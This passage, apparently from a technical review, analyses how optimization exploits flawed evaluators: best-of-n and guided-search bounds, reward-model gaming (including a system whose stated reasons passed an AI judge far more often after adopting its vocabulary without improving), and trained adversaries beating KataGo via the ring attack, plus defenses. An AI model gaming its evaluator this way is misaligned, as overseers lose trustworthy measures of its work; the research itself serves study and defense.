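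Ten million clean draws would limit the reach of best-of-1,000 to 0.03%. For an arbitrary policy at 10 nats, the same test would give a limit of 71%. Bringing that limit below 1% would require q to be under 10^−464, which no amount of sampling could establish. (Some token sequences are in fact rarer than this under an ordinary language model, including one that Kwa's group found by direct search.)

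A different test is to run best-of-n itself at several budgets and plot the average true value of the winners. Gui and colleagues prove a lemma on "invisible tails" that limits what this plot can reveal. Take two evaluators whose scores are equally informative everywhere except in the top fraction δ of the reference distribution. Their average true values with N draws then differ by at most

R · (1 − (1 − δ)^N) ≤ R · N · δ,

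where R is the range of the true value. The reasoning is the same as for A. The two evaluators can lead to different results only if the winner comes from the top fraction δ, and for that at least one draw has to land there.

Suppose all answers in the top ten-thousandth of scores are wrong under one evaluator and right under the other. If an optimizer picks the highest-scoring of N = 100 draws, the share of correct selections differs by one percentage point between the evaluators. The difference is 63 points with 10,000 draws and 99 with 50,000. A defect in the top fraction δ has little effect until N is near 1/δ, and it affects nearly every selection once N is a few times larger than that.

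Even a long rising curve can't rule out a later decline. For any curve measured up to K draws, Gui and colleagues can construct another that matches it as closely as they like up to that point but later loses all the benefit of selection. Their tests on public data used 32 answers per prompt, and they accept that a rising curve in those tests is no evidence about what happens with more answers per prompt.

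### Search that builds on earlier scores

In best-of-n, one candidate's score does not affect the next draw. Gradient methods, evolutionary search and trained adversaries use earlier scores to decide what to try next. Their later candidates therefore no longer come from the reference distribution, and nq does not bound their chance of finding a rare error.

More generally, the reach is at most the expected sum of q_t over all candidates, where q_t is the probability that candidate t lies in A, given all the results so far. For best-of-n, every q_t equals q, so the sum is nq. In a guided search, q_t can rise from one in a million to nearly 1.

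For example, suppose a state is a string of 20 yes-or-no choices and every string is equally likely under the reference distribution, so each has a probability of 1 in 1,048,576. Suppose also that the evaluator's one catastrophic error is at a particular string, and that the score rises by one point for every choice that matches it. A search that starts from a random string, flips the choices one at a time, and keeps each flip that raises the score will always reach the bad string within 21 evaluations, whereas best-of-21 finds it about 0.002% of the time.

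The search succeeds because scores rise as strings get closer to the bad one. If the evaluator gave every other string the same score, flipping choices would provide no guidance, and 21 evaluations would again have about a 0.002% chance of finding the bad string. The chance that a guided search finds an error therefore depends on the scores around it as well as on its rarity.

The guidance can come from different sources. Gradient methods use the evaluator's weights to compute which changes would raise the score. Evolutionary search makes small variations on the best candidates so far, and a trained adversary improves over many attempts against the same victim. Kwa and colleagues used gradient-guided search because random sampling explores the extreme tail inefficiently.

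Reinforcement learning starts from the untuned model, so a bad text to which that model gives a probability of one in a million is unlikely to appear in the early batches. But training can reach it gradually, as in the example of the 20 choices, by first reinforcing more common texts that share some of its features.

### What a method can represent and what it finds

The KL and coverage limits concern what a policy could do, while the harm depends on which policy an optimizer finds. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, uses this distinction to compare training a model's weights, selecting among its outputs, and revising a prompt that the model reuses. Each method with a given budget can represent a class of policies, but its search covers only part of that class. For instance, a language model typically gives every possible text some positive probability, but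 most texts remain out of practical reach.

Wahi measures a policy class's capacity for exploitation by the largest *gap* of any policy in it, where the gap is the policy's expected score minus its expected true value. A class that contains another has a largest gap at least as big. But a search through the larger class may miss a bad policy that a narrower search finds quickly.

A policy's KL divergence from the reference policy gives only an upper limit on how much the expected error can change. If all errors lie within an interval of width M, a policy d nats from the reference can change the expected error by at most M · √(d/2). Above 2 nats this limit is uninformative, because it exceeds M and the change can never be larger than M. Best-of-n sampling passes 2 nats at about 20 draws.

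A counterexample with three outputs shows that the farther class may be the less exploitable one. The outputs are equally likely and all worth 0, but the evaluator gives the second a score of 1. Each class contains the reference distribution and one alternative:

- The alternative in the far class has probabilities of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15. Its KL divergence is 0.280 nats, but it moves away from the overrated output, so the largest gap in the class is the 1/3 of the reference distribution itself.
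- The alternative in the near class has probabilities of 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27. Its divergence is only 0.013 nats, but it moves toward the overrated output and has a gap of 0.4.

Wahi's larger illustration has five outputs and two flawed evaluators, proxy A and proxy B. (Proxy A has no connection with the set A above.)

| Output | Reference probability | True value | Score, proxy A | Score, proxy B |
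| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Both proxies have a largest error of 0.9. Under proxy A it belongs to the rarest output, and under proxy B to the commonest. Three optimizers then work on these scores. Flexible reweighting, a stand-in for training, multiplies each probability by e^(λU), with λ up to 20. Best-of-n uses up to 4,096 draws. The stand-in for prompting can shift probability only along one fixed direction, either toward outputs d and e or toward output a, and only by a limited amount. The reference distribution has an average true value of 0.31, and the formulas give these results:

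| Optimizer | Proxy A, best true value | Proxy A, full budget | Proxy B, full budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flexible reweighting | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Best-of-n | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Limited prompting | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

Under proxy A, best-of-n does best with 8 draws, then gets worse as the rare output e comes to dominate its selections. Limited prompting largely avoids this decline because it can't concentrate on e. Under proxy B, the same restriction barely helps because the overrated output is already common. Best-of-n with just two draws lowers the true value from 0.31 to 0.18. Best-of-n ends up 5.3 nats from the reference under proxy A and only 0.69 nats away under proxy B, even though the outcome is worse under B.

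The illustration is exact arithmetic on invented numbers, and Wahi does not offer it as evidence of how often real systems fail. Real prompts may not behave like the limited family in the illustration. Wahi also cites a production system where an AI judge passed 23.1% of the system's stated reasons before one prompt revision and 80.0% after it. The revision adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary but did not make the system more precise at identifying defects.

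Combining methods can undo a limit that holds for each one separately. If a system revises its prompt and then applies best-of-n, Wahi points out that the limits on best-of-n apply relative to the model with the new prompt, not the original model. Suppose a new prompt raises the probability of a bad answer from one in a million to one in a thousand. The highest possible chance that best-of-64 selects a bad answer then rises from 0.0064% to 6.2%, although the number of draws has not changed.

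## Why tree search in Go seldom selects the value network's worst errors

Tree search uses earlier scores to decide where to look next, so the limit nq for independent draws does not apply to it. When the value network overrates a position, the search sends more playouts to the moves that lead there, which could make it unusually prone to errors. Several features of the search usually stop such a position from deciding the move, though each can fail.

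### One cycle of the search

In each playout, the program follows a path through the tree (selection), adds one position (expansion), scores it (evaluation), and updates the averages along the path (backup). The selection rule, known as PUCT, picks the move c that maximizes Q(c) + k · P(c) · √N / (1 + N(c)). A move without playouts has no average Q(c) yet, so Wu gives it the average of the position above it, minus 0.2 times the square root of the total policy probability of the moves already tried. If a playout reaches the end of the game, the actual result replaces the network's estimate.

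The program plays the move with the most playouts, so it selects an overrated move only if that move's average stays high long enough for the move to receive more playouts than any other.

### A small tree with an overrated move

Suppose the program can play move A, which has a policy probability of 98%, or move B, which has 2%. The value network scores each position by estimating the program's chance of winning. It scores the position after A, and every position that follows, at 0.55. B is a blunder, but the network scores the position after it at 0.95. The opponent can answer B with a natural reply, which has a probability of 80%, or a refutation, which has 20%. Positions after the natural reply still score 0.90, while those after the refutation correctly score 0.10.

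The formula sends the first 164 playouts to A, because B's default score of about 0.35 is too low. The 165th goes to B and returns 0.95, which makes B look far better than A. If ties go to the more probable move, the next six playouts follow the natural reply. The search then tries the refutation, and B loses its lead after five playouts there.

| Total playouts | Through A | Through B | Average score of B |
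| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 164 | 164 | 0 | none yet |
| 171 | 164 | 7 | 0.91 |
| 176 | 164 | 12 | 0.57 |
| 500 | 487 | 13 | 0.53 |

The program plays A, and an error of about 0.85 has cost it 13 playouts.

If the refutation instead has a policy probability of 0.1%, the search doesn't try it within 500 playouts, so B keeps an average of about 0.90 and receives every playout from the 165th onward. B overtakes A at playout 329 and finishes with 336 playouts to A's 164. The program also plays the blunder if the search examines the refutation but the value network misjudges the positions that follow.

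### The policy network as a reference distribution

A move with a lower policy probability gets its first playout much later. In this tree, B's first playout comes after 16 others if its probability is 10%, after 164 if it is 2%, and after about 35,000 if it is 0.1%. An error behind several improbable moves is even harder to reach.

Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, connected this behavior to KL penalties. Let π₀ be the policy network's distribution over moves, q(a) the average score of move a, and M the number of legal moves. They show that each move's share of the playouts approximates the distribution y that maximizes

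Σ q(a) · y(a) − λ · D_KL(π₀ ‖ y), where λ = k · √N / (M + N).

*Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) points out that the selection formula gives every move the same value at the exact optimum. Tree search therefore resembles training a language model with a KL penalty, where the policy network's move probabilities are the reference distribution.

The penalty is weaker than this resemblance suggests. In long searches λ shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so a search with a hundred times as many playouts has about a tenth of the penalty. The penalty also reverses the usual order of the two distributions. In the usual order, raising a one-in-a-million outcome to a probability of one half produces a divergence of about 6.2 nats, and rarer outcomes produce more. In the reversed order, the divergence is about 0.69 nats however rare the outcome was. The reversed penalty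 mainly discourages the search from neglecting moves that π₀ favors.

The policy network thus does more to delay an overrated move's first playout than to limit its share afterwards. Suppose again that every position beneath B scores 0.90. At 300 playouts, the exact optimum would give B 82% of the probability, but B's first playout came so late that its actual share is only 45%, and the program would still play A.

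Grill and colleagues treat this delay as a defect. The search may need many more playouts before the counts reflect a promising new position, and some moves would need a very large budget to receive even one playout. Their modified program used the exact optimum instead of the counts and outperformed the original in several domains. When the promising score is an error, however, the delay protects the search against it.

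The protection disappears if the policy network assigns high probability to the moves that lead to the error, or almost no probability to the refutation. Gleave and colleagues explain that the policy and value networks are typically two outputs of one network with shared early layers, so it is plausible that their errors would coincide in this way.

### Averages of many evaluations

A single position that scores 1 instead of 0 raises an average over 100 positions by only 0.01. If the errors were independent and the positions were a random sample, the typical error of the average would shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of positions.

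In a real search, averaging many evaluations may not cancel the value network's errors. Playouts go preferentially to lines that have scored well, including overrated ones. Positions in the same part of the tree also share most of their stones, so the network tends to make similar errors on them. If the network misjudges a ring of stones that stays on the board through most continuations, an average over thousands of positions containing it can be as wrong as a single estimate.

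Averages are also slow to reflect one decisive reply. In the small tree, B still averages 0.53 after 500 playouts, although the search has found a reply that leaves the program with a 10% chance of winning.

### The opponent's replies

An overestimate can influence the move only if it persists after the search examines the opponent's replies. Suppose the opponent has ten replies, all winning, and the value network mistakes each for a loss with an independent probability of 5%. The chance that it misjudges all ten is about one in 10^13. If only one of the ten replies wins, the chance that the network misjudges it is 5%. Search therefore protects much less against an overestimate that only one reply can refute.

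Choosing the best reply can also create errors. If all ten of the opponent's replies lose, there is a 40% chance that at least one looks like a win, and the search may then reject a good move. The same chance applies when the program chooses among ten losing moves of its own. Over many levels, these errors can make a deeper search worse than a shallow one, which is known as *game-tree pathology* or lookahead pathology.

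Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, trace the discovery of lookahead pathology, in which deeper search leads to worse decisions, to work by Beal, Nau and Pearl on artificial games in the early 1980s. They also report a 2010 explanation by Nau and colleagues for why it rarely occurs in real games. Pathology is worst when there are many legal moves, when neighboring positions have unrelated true values, and when the evaluator can give only a few different scores. In real games neighboring positions tend to have similar values, though Nau and colleagues did find pathology in some parts of chess and in variants of the board game Kalah.

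The older studies used minimax search, which passes the best score up the tree instead of an average. Nguyen and Ramanujan tested UCT, a form of Monte Carlo tree search without a policy network, on artificial games in which every position is a win or a loss. A *critical rate* sets how often a move other than the designated correct one turns a win into a loss. For each setting, they generated 500 games, drew the evaluator's scores from the distribution of evaluations by the chess program Stockfish, and ran between 10 and 100,000 playouts.

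When every alternative to the correct move lost, more search led to worse decisions at every setting tested. At a critical rate of 0.9, this happened mainly when there were many legal moves and the search explored widely. At 0.5, it almost never happened. About 40% to 50% of the chess positions sampled had a critical rate above 0.9.

They also prove that pathology can occur even when the evaluator makes no errors. Suppose each position has two legal moves and a winning player always has exactly one correct move. Deep in the tree, about two-thirds of the positions are wins for whoever is to move, whether the first move was right or wrong. A search that explores every line equally will therefore compute almost the same average for both moves. The proof requires an exploration constant large enough to make the search explore this evenly, so it does not cover KataGo, whose policy network concentrates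 the playouts on a few lines.

In ordinary games, KataGo gets stronger with more search, which is the opposite of pathology. Wang and colleagues found that its rating rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of visits, for networks of very different strengths. They estimate that it gains 1,762 Elo points at 512 playouts. About 325 of those points come from the first 8 playouts, and each doubling from 8 to 512 adds about 240. These figures are averages over whole games, so they could still hide particular positions where more search leads to a worse move.

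### Deeper lines

As the tree grows, each average includes more positions from several moves ahead. Many of these are easier to judge because a threatened capture has already succeeded or failed, or because the game has ended and its result is certain. Scores from these later positions can therefore correct an early overestimate.

This works only if the search follows the relevant line far enough. A Go expert on Wang's team chose ten positions from games that KataGo had lost to an early version of the trained adversary, each showing KataGo's last chance to win. With 1,600 visits, KataGo had played a wrong move in all ten. With 50,000 visits it preferred a winning move in five of them, and with 500,000 in eight. The team then took five such positions from games that KataGo had lost to a later adversary while using a million visits. Even with a billion visits, KataGo chose a losing move in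 all five.

### Training on the positions that search reaches

Self-play training tends to correct the errors that search exploits. If the value network overrates a position and the program plays toward it, the program will often lose from there, and the next round of training lowers the network's estimate of the position. KataGo's main training run in 2019 included 4.2 million such games. To make the games more varied, Wu mixed 25% random noise into the policy probabilities at the start of each full search and forced some extra playouts on moves that would otherwise get few.

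Training gives the value network far less guidance about positions that self-play does not reach. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) measured this in tic-tac-toe, where the true value of every legal position is known. They trained a small version of AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, until it played perfectly with search. Its value network still had large errors, which were greatest in positions that training had rarely or never visited.

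With a win worth 1 and a loss −1, the value network's squared error can be at most 4. It exceeded 3 in roughly 4% of all legal positions, where the network confidently predicted the wrong winner. On the positions that tested generalization, the average squared error was 1.44. Scoring every position 0 would have given a lower error, at most 1.

The policy and value outputs also contradicted each other in some positions, where the policy network chose the winning move but the value network predicted a loss. The training objective rewards each output separately and does not require them to agree. When Grupen's group started training games from random positions, the large value errors almost disappeared, but the contradictions remained common.

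Contradictions between the policy and value networks could help the search, since a sensible policy network can steer it away from a move that the value network overrates. They also make the value network's errors harder to notice, because the program keeps playing well. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes search as a "crutch" for the networks that leads them to generalize poorly.

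To find bad positions in larger games, Grupen and colleagues made the program play the move that its own search favored least. Over 100,000 games of Connect Four, this produced 52,768 different endgame positions with a squared error above 1. In tic-tac-toe on a four-by-four board, it produced 10,241, and three separately trained networks all made large errors on them. These results show how much the sampled errors can differ when the networks and search stay the same but the rule for choosing a move changes. The study does not cover Go, and its counts do not show what fraction of positions were bad.

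### Bad positions close to ordinary games

Such errors can also occur in positions that resemble normal play. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, found Go positions that KataGo misjudged even though they differed from positions in real games by only one or two stones. They added stones inside one side's territory and kept only those that a strong version of KataGo, running 800 simulations, rated as no more useful than a pass. The added stones also could not change the estimated chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points.

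An attack on a game succeeded if such stones made the program err badly in at least one position that it had handled correctly before. A bad error meant either a win estimate that was wrong by at least 50 points or a move that gave away at least 50 points. With up to two added stones, Lan's group had these success rates on 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Wrong win estimate | Losing move |
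| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 68% |

The paper's abstract says that KataGo with 50 simulations played a losing move in 58% of the games. In the detailed results, it played a losing move in 68% of the games (13 of 19), and 58% is the rate of wrong win estimates. With only one added stone, the rate of losing moves was 21%.

Search helped, but 50 simulations were sometimes too few. In one example, KataGo missed the right move because the policy network gave it too little probability. The mistakes also became less obvious with search. Amateur players could confirm that all the sampled losing moves by networks without search were losing, but they could confirm only 70% of those by programs that used it.

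The success rate per game is a poor measure of how common the bad positions are. The attack on KataGo's moves tested an average of about 90,000 positions per game when KataGo used 50 simulations. Positions that fool the search therefore exist close to ordinary play but seem to be rare even there.

Wang and colleagues object that the altered positions are unrealistic. KataGo's network receives the recent moves as well as the board, and the added stones appear as the latest moves. With two added stones, the move history shows KataGo having just played a pointless move. They add that an attacker who could dictate KataGo's moves could simply make it resign.

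Lan and colleagues' results partly support this objection, since they found that the programs relied too much on the last move. In their main example, even the network without search found the right answer when the history ended with a nearby move instead. Averaging the policy over the original history and a reordered one lowered the attack's success rate against the bare network from 84% to 58% with one stone, and from 100% to 89% with two. Many errors remained, so an implausible history does not explain all of them. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not systematically guide a program into these positions during a game.

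### The indirect evidence for light-tailed errors

Nobody appears to have directly measured the error tail under KataGo's own search. Doing so would require a sample of the positions that the search examines, weighted by their influence on the chosen move, together with their true values, which are unknown for most positions on a full-size Go board. The claim that errors are light-tailed under this search, meaning that errors close to 1 are very rare, is inferred from two other observations.

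Search makes KataGo much stronger. If it regularly selected positions that the value network severely overestimates, extra visits should help less or even do harm. But very rare disasters barely affect a rating. Between equal opponents, one additional loss in 2,000 games would lower a player's rating by only about a third of an Elo point.

KataGo's win estimates predict the results of its self-play games well, with a much lower prediction loss than in the games it loses to the adversary. Because this loss is an average, rare large errors barely change it. A 99% win estimate in a game that KataGo goes on to lose gives a loss of 4.6 nats for that position, but one such error in 10,000 positions raises the average by less than 0.0005 nats.

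Self-play results also cannot reveal a blind spot that both copies of KataGo share. If both treat a ring as safe, neither will try to capture it, and a win for the side with the ring will count as evidence that the estimate was right.

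## How trained adversaries reach those errors in Go

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that exploits a blind spot self-play left in KataGo. It beats a superhuman KataGo in almost every game, although human beginners can beat the adversary.

### Training against a frozen victim

The attacker in this setup can run KataGo's network on any position, but can't see its weights or compute gradients from them. On the board, the adversary can only place stones or pass, like any other player.

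Wang and colleagues trained the adversary in games against a frozen KataGo, the *victim*, instead of against copies of itself. They trained it only on the adversary's moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

The adversary also uses a different tree search. An ordinary search models the opponent as choosing moves much as the program itself would. On the victim's turns, the adversary's search instead draws a move from the victim's own policy network. An ordinary search would abandon a line once it found a strong reply, but this one keeps exploring the line if KataGo is unlikely to play that reply. This version leaves out the victim's own search, which another version simulates using more compute.

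The adversary's network starts from random weights. Against a full-strength KataGo it would lose nearly every game and learn little, just as a search for the bad string of 20 choices gets little guidance when every other string has the same score. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained it against an early, weak KataGo network and switched to a later one whenever the adversary won more than half its games. Once the adversary could beat the strongest network playing without search, they raised the victim's visits in stages to 131,072.

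Wang and colleagues' first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It did so by inducing KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. They then blocked this strategy with a hard-coded rule about passing and trained a second adversary against the patched program.

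This second adversary learned the ring attack gradually. After about 220 million training steps, it was beating the strongest network without search by capturing large groups of stones, most of which were not rings. It still lost almost every game when that network searched with 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps it relied mainly on rings, but it didn't begin to win consistently against a victim that searched until near 500 million.

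### The ring of stones

Go players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid. Connected stones of one color form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty.

The adversary first builds a small group that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it with stones that form a closed ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from the outside, trapping it between the small group and the outer stones. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group, a move that amateurs find easily. Instead it plays elsewhere until the adversary captures the whole ring.

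Wu suspects that the network passes information about liberties from stone to stone and doesn't detect when that information has travelled all the way around the ring. It would then count the same liberties several times and evaluate the ring as safe. Wang and colleagues tested the ring's role by changing one or two stones to break it, while leaving the score and the best next moves almost unchanged. Many KataGo networks evaluated the two versions very differently. This shows that the closed shape matters, but not that the network counts liberties more than once.

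### Results against KataGo and other programs

The adversary made 600 visits per move in these matches:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman above about 128 playouts per move. At ten million visits, one move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The last two win rates are each based on only 50 games, so they could be off by ten points or more.

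Wang and colleagues estimated that training the adversary took 14% as much compute as training KataGo. A later estimate of KataGo's compute lowers the share to 10%. The adversary played about a million training games, compared with KataGo's 57 million.

The adversary won despite being a weak Go player. A novice on the team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on the public server KGS it ranked about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

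Strange play alone did not reliably defeat KataGo either. Wang and colleagues wrote simple programs that played random moves, random moves near the edge, a spiral from the edge, or a mirror image of KataGo's last move. The best, which played random moves near the edge, won 45% of its games when KataGo played black without search. None worked well once KataGo searched with at least 4 visits.

People can learn the ring attack. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS in 14 of 15 games without computer help. *Human games*, the project's page of game records, reports that Pelrine captured the ring in the other game but the bot had enough points left to win. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, and beat KataGo and another strong program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits. Finding the attack took a large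 training run, but a person can use it without access to the victim's network.

In *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues developed a similar method. If one player's strategy is fixed, the game becomes a single-player problem, and reinforcement learning can search for the *best response*, the strategy that does best against that player. Their search also draws the opponent's moves from the opponent's own policy. In two small games, Liar's Dice and Leduc poker, the learned response gained between 86% and nearly 100% as much as the exact best response.

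Wang and colleagues report that the method of Timbers's group beat a version of AlphaZero at Go in 90% of games when AlphaZero played without search, and in 65% when it used 800 visits. They estimate that at 800 visits, this AlphaZero's strength was between that of a top-300 human player and slightly superhuman. KataGo is therefore not the only Go program with flaws of this kind. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out that both methods need a lot of computation because they depend on tree search.

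Timbers and colleagues also argue that the worst possible result is a poor measure of a program's strength. By the formal definition, a strong chess program that loses to one clever line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They propose also considering how much training it takes to find the exploit.

### Prediction loss with the same network

KataGo uses the same weights against the adversary as in self-play, so any difference in its errors comes from the positions that arise. Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds of game by *prediction loss*, −ln p, where p is the probability KataGo gave to the eventual winner. A 50% forecast has a loss of 0.69 nats whoever wins, and well-calibrated forecasts average no more than that.

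In games that the adversary won against KataGo playing with 4,096 visits, this loss stayed above the self-play baseline for most of the game and came close to it only 40 to 50 moves before the end. Leaving out the games that KataGo won makes its forecasts look worse, but the effect is small because KataGo won only a few percent of all the games.

This is the most direct evidence that the same evaluator can have very different errors on different states. However, prediction loss compares a forecast with the game's actual result, not the position's true value. For most of a typical game, KataGo is far ahead and would win if it defended the ring in time. Its 99% estimate is then correct about the position but wrong about how KataGo will play. The estimate becomes wrong about the position when KataGo makes the move after which the ring can't be saved.

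One game shows how long this kind of error can last. After move 189, KataGo could no longer save its ring or win with good play. Its estimated chance of winning swung up and down several times and was still 91% at move 248, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website. The adversary captured the ring at move 273.

A much smaller network can evaluate such unusual positions accurately if it has trained on them. In 250 games against the adversary that exploited early passing, KataGo's late forecasts of the final score were typically off by about 223 points, compared with 1.8 points for the adversary's forecasts. The adversary's network has about 1 million parameters, and KataGo's has about 47 million.

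The adversary's win rate roughly measures how often it reaches these errors. Pelrine examined a sample of its wins against the patched KataGo, and every one came from a capture that KataGo had misjudged. At 4,096 visits, the adversary therefore gets KataGo to choose a badly overrated position in roughly 97% of games. In ordinary play, such positions are so rare that Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited them since KataGo's release in 2019.

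### More search by the victim

More search makes KataGo harder to beat, but the ring still forms in games that KataGo wins. Pelrine studied ten of the adversary's losses to KataGo at 1,600 visits and found a ring, or a ring with one stone missing, in all ten. In four of them, the adversary could have captured the ring within two of its own turns but misplayed. In the other six, KataGo broke out, usually with moves that could equally have been routine play.

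The lower win rate at a million visits is also partly due to the adversary's own mistakes. It lost 9 of those 50 games, but in 5 of the 9 it had reached a winning position and then let the ring escape. Its search modeled KataGo as playing without search. When the team changed the adversary's search to simulate KataGo searching with 10 visits, it found the winning move in two of the five positions. With 100,000 simulated visits, it found the move in all five.

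The adversary can also adapt to a victim that searches more. Pelrine compared 25 wins by an earlier version, which had trained against KataGo using at most 256 visits, with 25 wins by the final version against KataGo using ten million visits. The average number of moves between KataGo's decisive mistake and the capture rose from 6.4 to 8.4. In the longer traps, KataGo has to look further ahead to see that it will lose the ring.

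### Training KataGo on ring positions

In December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-picked ring positions. Wu also added contrasting examples in which the same group had different numbers of liberties. By May 2023, KataGo was beating the original adversary in 94% of games without search and in all 50 test games at 32 visits.

Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, using about half as much compute as the original attack. The retrained adversary won 47% of its games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 at 100,000 visits. It still captured rings, but its win rate against the original KataGo fell from 97% to 56%.

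Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested KataGo's continued training on such positions along with two other defenses. One was nine rounds of alternating attack and defense, and the other was a different type of network. New adversaries defeated all three:

| Victim | Attack | Share of victim's training compute | Adversary's wins | With more victim search |
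| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift | 6% | 91% at 512 visits | falls sharply above 1,024 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 13% | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 9% | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | ring, ninth-round adversary | 26% | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | ring, separately trained adversary | 5% | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 |
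| Vision transformer | ring | 467% | 78% at 65,536 | not given |

These shares include the compute used to train any earlier adversary that training continued from. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network needed only 293 additional GPU-days, about 0.7% of the compute used to train that network.

In the gift attack, which does not involve a ring, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to recapture one. A rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids the recapture, so an adversary group that had seemed dead survives. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

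Wu added positions from both December attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the ring attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attack lost all 200 test games at 512 visits. The next adversary built a larger, more elongated ring and won 75% of its games. Pelrine imitated this attack by hand and beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on the third attempt.

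Training on known attacks therefore corrects the network's errors on those positions and similar ones, but leaves large errors on variants that a person would regard as the same trick. Wang and colleagues had thought it plausible that much more of this training would make attacks require an impractical amount of compute. They roughly estimated that winning 90% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits would take about 10,000 GPU-days. Tseng and colleagues reached a 75% win rate against the May 2024 network, which had more than twice as much training on ring positions, using a total of 3,671 GPU-days. These results give no sign that the compute needed was becoming impractical by then, although the two groups used somewhat different training settings.

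KataGo's developers began releasing larger and stronger networks in May 2024. Tseng and colleagues did not attack these networks, so their results don't show whether the newest versions of KataGo have the same weakness.

### Nine rounds of attack and defense

Wu's method depends on people choosing the training positions. Tseng and colleagues tried to automate the process, starting from the original KataGo and the original adversary. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until its win rate against that adversary leveled off. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo.

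Every new KataGo learned to beat the previous adversary in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, but rarely in all of them. Every new adversary attacked a ring again, though the ring's size and location and the shape of the stones inside it varied. Tseng and colleagues judge that a person who could beat one variant could almost certainly beat them all.

The final KataGo gained some protection. Tseng and colleagues trained two more adversaries against it without using the intermediate versions. These adversaries won 81% and 91% of their games at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. Those low win rates don't show that a moderate amount of search makes KataGo safe, because the ninth-round adversary still won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits. The two new training runs had failed to find a way to exploit a weakness that was still there at high visits.

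Finding attacks also took far more compute than learning to resist them. Over the nine rounds, the adversaries used 5,114 GPU-days and the defending KataGo used 282. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program robust, but that would require ways to find attacks with less compute or networks that generalize better from each attack.

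### A network with a different architecture

KataGo and several other programs with the same weakness use convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighborhoods of the board. Such a network might learn a local method of judging groups that fails on large rings. To test this explanation, Tseng and colleagues used self-play to train a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. At 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professionals.

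The original adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits, though it had never played against a transformer before. After more training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The adversary's total training compute was 467% of the transformer's because the transformer's training had been short, but the additional training took only about 73% as much compute as the transformer's training.

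The transformer misjudged rings even on an 11-by-11 board. In one position that black was winning, it estimated white's winning chance at 79.9% on average with 512 visits. When Tseng and colleagues swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. More search also helped in this case, lowering the estimate for the original position to 6.5% at 2,048 visits.

Convolutional networks are therefore not the only cause of the weakness, though a much deeper transformer might still avoid it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play contributes. A program playing itself faces an opponent that is equally strong and judges positions the same way, so it has little reason to explore, and a shared blind spot can persist. The transformer became vulnerable early in training, and as it grew stronger at ordinary Go, it also lost more often to the original adversary.

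## Measured error tails in language-model reward models

A reward model's errors are hard to measure directly because no final result shows how good an ordinary answer to a prompt was. In 2024, Kwa and colleagues measured the tail of the scores instead. A score is the sum of true value and error, so they took a light-tailed score as a strong sign of light-tailed error. The exception, which they consider unusual, is when true value and error are both heavy-tailed but cancel in the sum. Studies from 2026 use mathematics and programming problems, where software can check each answer, so they can test whether the highest-scoring answers are correct.

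### Reading a tail from a sample

Kwa and colleagues used two standard tools. One is the *probability plot*, which sorts the scores and plots each one against the value expected at that rank under a reference distribution, such as the normal. The points form a straight line if the distribution fits and curve upward at the top end if the real tail is heavier.

The *Hill estimator* takes the k largest values and compares each with the next value below them:

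(1/k) · Σ log(x₍ᵢ₎ / x₍ₖ₊₁₎), summed over i = 1 to k.

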